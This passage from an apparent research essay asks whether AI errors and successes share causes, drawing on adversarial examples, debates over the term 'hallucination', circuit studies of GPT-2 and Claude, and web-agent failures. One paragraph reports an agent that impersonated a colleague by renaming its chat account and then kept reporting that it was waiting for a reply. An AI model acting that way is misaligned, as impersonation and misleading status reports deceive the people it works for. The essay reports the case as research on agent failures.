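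In a harder version, they gave all the altered images in a category the same wrong label. For example, every altered dog might be labelled a frog. A classifier that learned what people see in these pictures would call every real dog a frog and get nothing right. The new classifier still got 43.7 per cent right. It must have learned from the nearly invisible alterations, so these contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs.

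The classifier that calls an altered dog a frog is like the one that recognised wolves by the snow, except that people cannot see the pattern it uses. The same pattern helps it recognise real frogs. Ilyas and colleagues point out that training a classifier only for accuracy does not favour ears and tails over other patterns that work equally well. The classifier's concepts may be very unlike ours, but if so, they are equally unlike ours when it is right. The experiment therefore supports the shared-terms view, even though it began with some of the least human-like errors known.

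### Artefacts

Buckner thought researchers had been too quick to divide all patterns into signal and noise. He proposed a third category, the artefact, which is a pattern that comes partly from the world and partly from the way someone records or processes it. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about where the light was, but there was no glowing disc in the scene. He also describes how, when he cycled through a certain forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees used to give him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura was an excellent sign that he was in the forest, though the shape he saw was not part of the forest.

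The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found might be artefacts of this kind, or they might be real properties of frogs that people can't see. Some birds, for example, see colours in feathers that look uniformly dark to us. Buckner thought the difference could matter a great deal to science, because networks that predict how proteins fold might depend on patterns that no person can grasp. Biologists might miss real discoveries if they discarded all such patterns, or end up studying artefacts if they trusted them all.

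He suggested that researchers look for the same pattern with very different methods and check whether changing the pattern changes anything else. Taking migraine medicine, for instance, does not change the trees. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tried something like the first check. They made pictures containing mainly patterns that people cannot see, and trained networks on them in several ways. A network trained with labels reached 64.5 per cent of the accuracy it would have had with ordinary pictures. Networks that learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture or by removing noise from pictures, reached only 7 and 14 per cent.

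Li and colleagues concluded that the patterns were shortcuts specific to one way of training. This fits Buckner's idea of an artefact quite well, but the patterns were still useful, because the network trained with labels could use them on ordinary photographs. The other networks may also have learned patterns that people can't see. The patterns Li and colleagues studied came from a classifier trained with labels, and a different kind of training might produce invisible patterns of its own.

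Whether something is an artefact also depends on what people want. J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his *Star Trek* film with lens flares. Someone who mistook one for a weapon firing would be misled by the same optics that a photographer can use to work out where the sun was. So "artefact" is a new concept for machine learning, but it applies to successes as well as failures. The same is true of much of the vocabulary in this debate, and people can easily mistake the need for new concepts for support for the separate-terms view.

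### Features that share space

Ilyas and colleagues explained where the patterns come from, but not why a network is so sensitive to them. A more recent explanation starts from superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (These are features in the usual sense of patterns of activity.) With two dimensions, a network could keep two features entirely separate by placing them at right angles. If it has to represent seven, it must spread them out like the hands of several clocks on one dial, and each will overlap with some of the others. If feature *i* has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, and every direction has length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

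$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, because few features are active in an ordinary picture. But if an attacker raises 50 unrelated features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with "car" by 0.2, the reading for "car" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as much as if a car had appeared.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on tiny networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. They found indirect signs of the same reduction in a full-sized image classifier, but they could not directly change its superposition to see whether it became harder to fool.

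The account also makes precise predictions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a small network from the directions of its features. The attacks found by a standard search closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial example. The account explains, too, why some attacks fool several networks. Attacks carried over to a second network about 5 per cent of the time when the two networks' features were arranged differently, and 98 per cent of the time when the arrangements were nearly the same.

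In larger image classifiers, the results depended on how much the researchers compressed the last layer. With two dimensions for ten categories, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although some attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues therefore say superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be the only cause.

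Superposition also explains successes. Without it, a network of the same size could represent far fewer things, so the overlap that lets an attacker make the network classify a truck as a car also helps the network recognise so many categories. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition accounts for the result of Ilyas and colleagues too, because an attack combines parts of the network that are useful on ordinary pictures.

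### Names for false answers

A similar dispute concerns what to call chatbots' false answers. In *Just noise in the neurons*, Von Csefalvay traces the word "hallucination" to a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade about sharpening pictures of faces. A program that sharpens a blurred face has to add detail that is not in the picture. In that sense, accurate detail would be as much a hallucination as inaccurate detail.

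In its everyday sense, "hallucination" describes a lapse in someone who usually perceives the world correctly. Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, but he normally sees what is in front of him. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use this example in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* to argue that the word wrongly implies a chatbot normally has reliable contact with the world. In their view, it never had such contact and is built only to produce text that sounds human.

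In 2024 Hicks and colleagues proposed "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for whether it is true. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*), and Hicks and colleagues accept that a chatbot bullshits even when it is right. The term therefore implies that true and false answers arise in the same way, even though it sounds like a word for failures.

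*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt was describing agents, and that a chatbot is not one. Hicks and colleagues reply, in effect, that something unable to care about truth is indifferent to it. But a thermometer cannot care about truth either, and nobody calls its readings bullshit, because they depend on the temperature. So the argument also needs the claim that a chatbot's answers do not depend on the facts in a comparable way. Hicks and colleagues saw little reason to think that internal representations lay behind the answers, but Anthropic's experiment with the capital of Texas is some evidence that such representations do, at least for familiar facts.

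"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. Several writers surveyed in *Machine Mirages* (Tembine, 2025) prefer it to "hallucination". The term implies that a model's true answers come from memory and its false ones from something else. It therefore fits the separate-terms view better than "bullshit" does, and researchers can test the implication by looking inside a model.

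Tembine lists 34 kinds of error, including "semantic reheating", in which a model presents old phrases as new, and the "semiotic Frankenstein effect", in which it combines truths and inventions into a coherent fiction. He argues that words borrowed from psychology are unclear until someone defines them mathematically for machines. But he attributes most of these errors to the training data, whose patterns and omissions a model absorbs. A long list of names for errors is therefore compatible with a single account of where they come from.

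Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *‘AI lost the prompt!’*, apply Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between errors and irregularities. If a chatbot dates a battle a year too early, that is an error, because a person could misremember the date in the same way. If it wrote that the battle had ended before either army existed, readers would not know what to make of it. Ariso and Bannister call such an output an irregularity, because it violates certainties that people rely on to understand each other at all. Stich's factory worker Otto, who saw the red light but never thought of ordering the evacuation, is a similar human case.

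"Irregularity" describes how an output seems to a reader and does not specify its cause, so the term does not imply that true answers are produced by a different process. A researcher may even find that the cause is ordinary, as when a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because it relies on a grammatical shortcut.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" as metaphors from human psychology. They explain factual mistakes by the way chatbots detect statistical patterns in their training data, which also explains true answers. In the version published in 2026, they ask what we would lose by giving up mental metaphors altogether. One replacement, according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, is Emily Bender and Nanna Inie's "undesirable output". That phrase makes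 no claim about the cause, but it also covers true answers that are rude. If we gave up "confabulation", we would lose a definite guess about the cause that researchers can check, though it might be wrong.

### What a new term should predict

A new term is worth adding if it helps someone predict which inputs will cause failures or which repair will work. "Bullshit" gives an engineer little help with either. It applies to every answer a chatbot gives, so it cannot help identify the questions the chatbot will get wrong. It also does not distinguish between chatbots. None of them can care about truth, so all are bullshitters to the same degree, even though some guess far more often than others. Hicks and colleagues mainly wanted to stop people from trusting chatbots too much or blaming them instead of their makers, and the word may well do that.

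"Adversarial bug" is a better candidate for a concept specific to errors. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* for altered pictures that exploit a blind spot in one particular network instead of a pattern in the data. To find these bugs, they trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an alteration as a bug if it fooled the original network but hardly affected the other four. The fault lies in the individual network and not in the design it shares with the others, though each of the others probably has blind spots of its own.

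Knowing that an adversarial example is a bug helps predict quite a lot about how it will behave. When Crawford and colleagues made bugs, pictures designed to fool one network and not the others, small random changes such as flipping or rotating the picture restored the right answer about 86 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for ordinary adversarial examples. They also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. A classifier trained on ordinary adversarial examples got 62 per cent of normal photographs right, but one trained on bugs got only 11 per cent, barely better than guessing. Bugs therefore seem to contribute nothing to the network's successes, which makes them the best evidence in this research that AI errors need concepts of their own.

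Crawford and colleagues also noticed that bugs occur where a network's answer changes abruptly. This suggested a training method that favours weights that can be altered slightly without changing the results much. With attacks limited to 3 steps of brightness, this training reduced the share of successful attacks that were bugs from 32 to 8 per cent by one of their measures. But the network still got only 7.5 per cent of attacked pictures right, up from 3.7 per cent, because attackers could still use the patterns that help it recognise ordinary photographs. Training on altered pictures with the correct labels, which makes a network rely less on those patterns, raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 83 per cent but lowered it on ordinary photographs from 94 to 88 per cent.

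## Do the same internal parts produce right and wrong answers?

GPT-2 small's preference for "Courtney" is an everyday error, unlike adversarial bugs, which somebody creates on purpose. Researchers have looked inside the network to see which parts produced the error and whether those parts also produce right answers.

The five views lead to different expectations about what researchers would find. On Mach's view, the attention heads that pick the right name in other sentences would also have picked "Courtney" in this one. Someone who explains failure by function would look for a part that did not do its job, such as a head that should have suppressed the repeated name. If something interfered with a real ability, the model's usual method should still be there, along with whatever disrupted it. A follower of Polanyi would expect a description of that method to explain only the right answers.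 If AI errors need concepts of their own, researchers might find parts that produce errors and contribute nothing to successes, as seems to be true of adversarial bugs.

### A circuit that corrects the model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) published a circuit for this task and sorted its 26 heads into seven groups. Seven heads detect the repeated name, and two others help by recording which word precedes which. Four inhibition heads send a signal that suppresses the repeated name, and three copying heads write the other name to the output. If researchers disable those three, eight backup heads copy names in much the same way. Two negative heads lower the score of whichever name they read.

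Zhang and colleagues tested this circuit by ablation. They kept the 26 heads running at the positions that Wang and colleagues had identified, and replaced the output of every other head with its average over 128 sentences on the same pattern, with three different names and none repeated. They left the network's other layers, which process each word's position separately, unchanged. This average carries no information about the particular object in the sentence, so those heads could no longer pass on anything specific to "bone".

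The researchers then counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the full model. They did this separately for the sentences that the model got right and those it got wrong. If $M(x)$ is the model's choice for sentence $x$, $C(x)$ is the circuit's choice and $y(x)$ is the right name, the two measures are

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P\big(C(x)=M(x) \mid M(x)=y(x)\big)$$

$$A_{\text{err}} = P\big(C(x)=M(x) \mid M(x)\neq y(x)\big)$$

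They called these correct agreement and error agreement. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that always picked the right one would have 100 per cent correct agreement and zero error agreement.

The published circuit comes fairly close to that. It reproduces 99.5 per cent of the model's right answers but only 15.2 per cent of its wrong ones, so in most of the sentences where GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name higher, the circuit ranks the right one higher. By these figures, the circuit would get roughly 600 of the 100,000 test sentences wrong, compared with the model's 884, and most of those 600 would be sentences the model gets right.

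Earlier tests could easily miss this because they used averages. A common score compares a circuit's average preference for the right name with the full model's, which is set to 1. The published circuit scores 0.956. The model is right about 99 per cent of the time, so its errors hardly affect the average.

Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits that three automatic methods found. The table's last column covers only right answers that the model chose by margins as narrow as those of its errors.

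| Circuit | Right answers reproduced (%) | Wrong answers reproduced (%) | Right answers reproduced, close calls only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.1 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 81.9 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.0 |

The automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's own scores, whether or not its answer was right. But the model got only 135 of the 13,000 sentences used in the search wrong, so a circuit could match the scores well overall and still fail to reproduce most of the errors. When the researchers gave the errors half the total weight in one of these searches, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9 to 37 per cent on errors but fell from 99 to 91 per cent on correct answers.

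The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce wrong answers less well than right ones. Gemma-2, a more recent language model from Google, got 38 per cent of a set of science questions wrong, so the search for a circuit had plenty of errors to work from. A circuit with 1 per cent of the model's connections reproduced 80 per cent of the model's right answers but only 54 per cent of its wrong ones.

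### What the bone did

To find out what the published circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of head and position for additions that would restore the lost errors, and selected 63. The search rewarded higher error agreement and penalised lost right answers and circuit size.

The researchers tried the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, which means that the circuit now reproduced 137 more of the errors. Correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points, a loss of 106 sentences. (On a further sample of 5,200 sentences it fell by 0.85 points, more than the half a point that the researchers had been willing to accept.)

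A larger circuit will usually behave more like the full model, so some improvement was to be expected. But similar sets of additions chosen at random brought error agreement to only 17 to 41 per cent. Simply adding a fixed bonus to the repeated name's score, large enough to lose as many right answers as the 63 additions did, brought it to 20 per cent. The published circuit therefore lacked something that helps determine which sentences go wrong, rather than just favouring the right name a little too much.

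In the Sara sentence, this was information about the object. How much an attention head copies from an earlier word depends on how well a query computed at the head's own position matches a key computed at the earlier word. Normally, the inhibition heads alter the copying heads' queries so that they match "Courtney" poorly. The added heads bring in information about "bone", which changes what the inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney". As a result, the copying heads' queries match "Courtney" better, and these heads copy the matching name, as they always do.

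Zhang and colleagues tested this account in both directions. When they fed only the enlarged circuit's altered inhibition signal into the original circuit's copying heads, the original circuit chose the wrong name in 120 of the 137 sentences. The switch to "snack" had corrected 107 of the 137, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when the researchers held the inhibition signal at its value from before the switch. So the object word acts largely, but not entirely, through the inhibition heads. Why "bone" has this effect is still unknown.

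The model can also go wrong in a second way. In a sentence where it chose Vanessa over Katie, five heads in the first layer changed how the network represented "Katie". The main copying heads then copied less from that name, and the negative heads read more from it. Altering only the keys at the correct name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, either change alone must have been enough in at least 18 sentences.

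Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also tested GPT-2 small and found an even stronger effect of the object word. They used 300 similar sentences with eight different objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and 19 of the other 255. But the failures in the two studies may not be of the same kind. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue with any word, so following "gave the keys to" with "the" would count as a failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names.

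Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found a feature that was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes but did not cause the failures, at least not by itself. Its published label was "cryptographic keys", and it was active because the word "keys" was there. When the researchers removed the feature, the model got 2 of the 45 sentences about keys right, instead of 3. This matters for any search for parts of a network that exist only for errors, because a part that is active almost only when the model fails may have no effect on the failure.

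### Close calls

When a model makes an error, the right and wrong answers tend to have nearly the same score. Any imperfect copy of the model is likely to answer differently in such cases, so if circuits often fail to reproduce the model's errors, that might only mean that the circuits are imprecise.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a right answer that was about equally close. For the published circuit, agreement on right answers fell from 99.5 per cent to 94.9 per cent, while agreement on errors stayed near 15 per cent. Closeness therefore explains very little of the gap in this case, but it explains much more in others. On a set of hard science questions, a small circuit for Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80 per cent of the right answers and 55 per cent of the errors. But it reproduced only 47 per cent of the right answers that were as close as the errors, so it was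 slightly better at reproducing errors than right answers of similar closeness.

Not all circuits reproduce right answers better than errors. The researchers also studied a small network that completes the documentation of Python programs by choosing among 14 possible words. One automatically found circuit reproduced 69 per cent of this network's errors and 66 per cent of its right answers.

The numbers also depend on the method of ablation. Zhang and colleagues sometimes replaced the output of the omitted heads with the same heads' output on one other sentence, rather than with an average. The published circuit for names then reproduced 41 per cent of errors, up from 15, but only 91 per cent of right answers. The 15 per cent figure is therefore not a property of the circuit alone. The detailed tracing covers a single circuit in a small model from 2019, so other models may make their mistakes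 quite differently.

### More parts or different parts

These results could be read as supporting the separate-terms view. Averaging out everything except 26 heads preserves nearly all the successes and removes most of the errors, which suggests that the errors come from outside those heads.

GPT-2 small still uses the 26 heads when it makes these errors. When it prefers "Courtney", the inhibition heads still send a signal and the copying heads still copy a name, but the added heads change an input to this process. Two of the five first-layer heads that alter "Katie" were already in the published circuit, where they help detect repeated names at a different position in the sentence.

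The 63 additions also help to explain successes. With replacements taken from one other sentence, they raised error agreement from 41 to 61 per cent and correct agreement from 91 to 98 per cent. Parts that served only errors could not have raised correct agreement. When the replacements were averages, the additions slightly reduced correct agreement, so their contribution to successes is less certain than their contribution to errors. Still, the evidence fits a longer list of parts better than a separate mechanism for errors.

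The result is weaker evidence that no new *kind* of part is involved, because the search could add only attention heads and so could not have found any other kind. But it is hard to think what another kind would be in a network built from the same few types of unit repeated many times. A defender of the separate-terms view would do better to look for a difference in the parts' roles.

Interference describes the Sara sentence rather well. GPT-2 small has a method that usually finds the right name. Information about the object disrupts that method in this sentence, and the method still works when researchers average the information out. This is part of what a defender of Polanyi would have to show before calling "bone" a disturbance. But the disturbance is an ordinary part of the input that has a bad effect in certain combinations.

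Saying that the inhibition heads failed to suppress the repeated name also helps the investigator look in the right place, a little like saying that the brake switch failed to turn on the lights. But the heads had not broken. They responded to their inputs as their weights determined, and the investigator still has to find out why those inputs led to a poor signal.

### Sums by many small rules

GPT-2 small has something like a single method for names, which other information can disrupt, but some models have no single method for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to produce most of the right answers. They could match 91 per cent of these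 units to simple rules. One unit, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns in the two numbers, such as the first being even.

No rule of this kind can find the answer alone. Suppose one rule raises the score of every number from 150 to 180, and another raises every number that ends in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178 equally, so the model needs a third rule to pick out 158, the right answer. If the third rule responds only weakly to this particular sum, a small influence from elsewhere may make 168 win. Most of the wrong answer's score would then come from the same rules that support the right one.

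To study real errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong, so the errors were not due to a shortage of rules, as they had first suspected. But the rules gave the right answer less total support in those sums, either because a unit failed to respond to a sum that fitted its rule or because it raised the right number's score too little.

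This is a shared-terms explanation, since the strength of the same rules explains both right and wrong answers. But the difference in support was slight and cannot explain why the model gave one wrong number instead of another. Nikankin and colleagues also identified the important units using only sums the model got right. Given what Zhang and colleagues found later, this method could well have missed units that push the model towards wrong answers.

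Larger and more recent models may still combine the results of partial rules. Claude, for example, adds numbers using one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. If one path went wrong, Claude could give an answer that was about the right size but ended in the wrong digit, or the reverse.

### Checking that the numbers agree

Some errors come from a rule that works exactly as usual. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small language models to judge whether short solutions to arithmetic problems were valid. The models could often detect an error when the conclusion didn't match it, as when a solution said "5 + 8 = 16" but concluded that Jane has 13 apples. Average accuracy on such errors ranged from about 60 per cent for the weakest model to 99 per cent for the best. All four had great difficulty when the conclusion repeated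 the wrong sum and gave Jane 16 apples, and the weakest model's accuracy fell to 12 per cent.

When the four models had to complete the sums themselves, they got every one right. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models judged the solutions largely using "consistency heads", which respond when the digits of the two stated results match. These heads help to reveal an error if the solution gives 16 in one place and 13 in the other, but not if it gives 16 in both.

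The same check leads to a right verdict on one solution and a wrong verdict on another. When a model approves a correct solution, it may well do so only because the numbers match, much like a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow in the photo.

The researchers found that the models check consistency in their middle layers, but the correct sum becomes available only in later ones. This could explain why a model that can add does not use the result. To test this, they added internal activity from layer 22 of the weakest model, where the sum was available, to layer 1. Its accuracy on the solutions with matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The added information came from the model's own calculation, so this is good evidence that the model had the ability but was not using it.

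The four models had at most 3.8 billion weights and gave their verdicts without first writing out any working. A model that writes out its working can put the correct sum into the text before it judges the solution, and its early layers can then use that sum. The same gap between layers would therefore do less damage in a reasoning model, although it might still affect a model that wrote nothing down.

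### A familiar name

Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination left open whether a model uses the same parts when it recalls a fact as when it makes one up. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) partly answer this question for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's own units. They used the copy to trace how features affected one another on a particular question, then checked the results by changing those features in the real model.

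When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it had no record of a sports figure with that name. This response came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever Claude replies to a user. When Claude was asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball". Researchers could also make Claude hallucinate by activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. Claude then named sports, including chess, apparently at random.

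They also found a hallucination they had not caused. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the same "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though Claude could not reliably name one of his papers.

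The same switch therefore explains why Claude answers both the question about Jordan and the one about Karpathy. The steps after the refusal is off may differ. Features specific to Jordan supported the answer "basketball", as did a general tendency to name a sport when a question mentions sport. An invented answer about Batkin could draw only on the general tendency. Here the failure seems to involve fewer parts than the success, whereas GPT-2 small's errors over names involve more.

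The general tendency to name a sport is a plausible source of false answers, but it also contributed to the true answer about Jordan. The word "confabulation" may therefore mislead, because it implies that true answers come from memory and false ones from something else. It might be better to say that the model guesses in both cases, and that memory contributes only to the true answers.

The evidence for the switch is good but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan did not make Claude refuse, although the researchers' account suggests that it should have. The Karpathy example is also only one hallucination. But *Do I Know This Entity?* describes similar features in other language models, including some that recognise athletes and films.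 The researchers could make a chatbot refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones by changing these features. They had found the features in a version of the model without chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

However, not all hallucinations involve similar internal states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that do not. The researchers trained models to decline questions that had led to false answers of the second kind. The models then tended to decline new questions of that kind, but they declined only 28 per cent of the questions that led to false answers drawing on learned knowledge. The researchers conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the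 answer is true.

If that is right, a monitor that examines a model's internals could catch many answers that aren't based on knowledge of the subject. It would be less likely to catch an answer like the one about Karpathy, which fits his field and so probably draws on real knowledge about him. Both are called "hallucinations", but a developer may need a different method to prevent each.

### How much researchers can explain

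These explanations cover only a small part of what language models do. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful explanations captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Even in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, the enlarged circuit missed a quarter of the errors on one type of sentence. In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

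The errors that researchers have explained are also a biased sample. Researchers can trace an error most easily when it has a few strong influences and involves parts they already know from studying successes. They would probably find nothing worth publishing if they used the same methods on an error that came from thousands of weak influences or from parts nobody had yet described. The traced cases show that familiar parts can produce wrong answers, but familiar parts probably explain a smaller share of all errors than of the traced ones.

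## Can the errors of agents and robots be traced in the same way?

GPT-2 small makes its mistake about Sara and Courtney in a single prediction, but an agent's errors are harder to isolate. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as clicking a link, receives the result and chooses again, often dozens of times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

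No single prediction explains this failure. The agent could still have asked the right person after renaming the account, and a check on any later turn might have revealed that the message had gone to the wrong person. Researchers developed most of their methods for looking inside models on short tasks that the models usually get right, and these methods may lack the terms for failures that build up over many steps. That gap alone would not support the view that failures need separate terms, because long successes also build up over many steps.

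### Buttons that do not exist

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the standard methods on a common error of web agents in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They had Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, they gave the model a list of the actions available on the page and told it to choose only from that list. Over 300 episodes the model took 2,071 actions, and in 32.6 per cent of them it named a page element that did not exist. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The page had no such box, though the model could have clicked "Shop".

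The researchers first trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity at one point into a score for how likely an error is. The probe reached an AUC of 0.80 using activity from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This means it scores a randomly chosen invented action higher than a randomly chosen valid one 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

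A probe may pick up something that accompanies errors without causing them, as the feature for "cryptographic keys" did in GPT-2 small. Aghzal and colleagues therefore also steered the model by adding activity in the direction the probe associated with valid actions. Steering just as the model began to specify the page element corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and broke 7 per cent of the valid ones. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the probe had given its early warning, corrected at most 41.5 per cent.

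If the agent's mix of actions stayed the same, the stronger steering would cut the share of invented actions from about 33 per cent to just under 10. This estimate is rough, since the reported percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 41 errors. An error also counts as corrected if the new action is on the list, even if that action doesn't help with the task. For example, an agent looking for a Tesla would count as corrected if it clicked on the privacy policy instead of an imaginary search box.

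Li and Li (2026) found in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* that this distinction matters in practice. They steered models that had to choose whether to use a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. In one model, steering corrected 107 wrong choices but turned 46 others into different wrong choices. It also turned 52 of the 93 correct choices it was applied to into wrong ones, which can't be seen from the net gain of 55 alone.

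The web agent's steering direction also depended on the prompt's layout. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in the data format they had trained the probe on, steering corrected only 58 per cent of the errors. A direction that simply represented "this element does not exist" should have worked about equally well with both layouts.

### Why the researchers found no circuit

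Steering changes the activity of a whole layer, so correcting an error this way does not show which components caused it. When the researchers instead strengthened or weakened chosen components, the best of dozens of combinations fixed 8.9 per cent of the errors. Researchers who study circuits assume that a few components produce most of a behaviour, as they do when GPT-2 small picks the right name. In the web agent, many components seem to contribute.

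The researchers could not find a consistent cause in the input either. Scrambling the list of actions strongly affected how likely the model was to write "Search", but did not reveal what about the list mattered. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, so it could recover the element's name from its record of past actions even when the list was unreadable.

Another assumption is that researchers can compare two inputs that differ in one respect, like the sentence about a bone and the same sentence about a snack. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make such pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen and running the step again. The agent invented an action in only 38 per cent of these reruns. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original run and the rerun 28 per cent of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different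 pages. Activity copied from one run into the other would then have had little to do with the situation there.

The methods also assume that a decision happens at one moment. The probe partly predicted errors before the model wrote anything and did better at later points, and Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model was already committed to the error early on. But some pages make an error more likely, for instance because they have no search box, and the probe could have detected this before the model had chosen an action. Steering at the end of the prompt did prevent some errors, however, so the activity there had at least some influence.

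Some agent errors are easier to locate. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) studied 198 cases in which a model chose the wrong tool for a single request. In 80 per cent of them, the model's attention heads attended more to the description of the right tool than to any other. Strengthening this attention corrected 91 per cent of the choices, whereas moving the right tool to the top of the prompt corrected only 18 per cent. The problem therefore seems to lie late in the network, where the model turns the information into a choice. But this correction requires knowing the right tool in advance. A version without this knowledge helped with single requests but made the model 27 percentage points worse on tasks with several steps.

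### Gibberish and plausible mistakes

Aghzal and colleagues also caused errors on purpose, and these looked different from the agent's natural errors. When they amplified one component in layer 15 tenfold, a valid name for a page element became "VA R-1000000000" followed by more of the same. The natural errors were well formed, like the search box on the CarMax page, and reflected a sensible plan that did not fit the page. Words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" appeared in the model's later layers before it wrote these errors, and the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one.

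Damaging a component produced gibberish, whereas the imaginary search box would have been a good choice on a site that had one. This difference suggests that the natural error was not a breakdown, like a burnt-out transistor in a chess computer, since one might expect a breakdown to resemble the effects of damage. For this kind of error, saying that the model followed a usual plan without checking it against the page is more informative than looking for a part that stopped working.

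The contrast is less clear than it looks in the best examples. Some of the disturbed outputs were ordinary words, such as "guides", and one intervention merely turned "job-seekers" into "for-job-seekers". Multiplying a component's output by ten is also crude damage, and a subtler fault might cause a more plausible error. The researchers compared examples and did not count how many errors of each kind were well formed. The study gives a reason to doubt that breakdown is a good general model of agents' failures, but it covered only one model and one type of error, so it cannot rule out breakdown elsewhere.

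### The cause of one accident

After a robot injures someone, investigators need to know what caused that accident, but interpretability research mostly identifies which concepts a model represents in general. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, calls this difference the "concept–malfunction gap" and argues that theories of actual causation, which concern the causes of single events, could help close it.

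In a standard example from these theories, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock, which was right behind, would have broken it otherwise. To show this, we imagine that Suzy did not throw, but keep fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. In that case, the bottle would not have broken. Billy's throw is a backup, and a learned model can also contain backups.

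Ko's toy example is a robot moving at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. The accident occurs if it comes within 0.3 metres. Its acceleration is

$$a = -2h(1-s) + g, \qquad g = 4\max(0,\,1-v)$$

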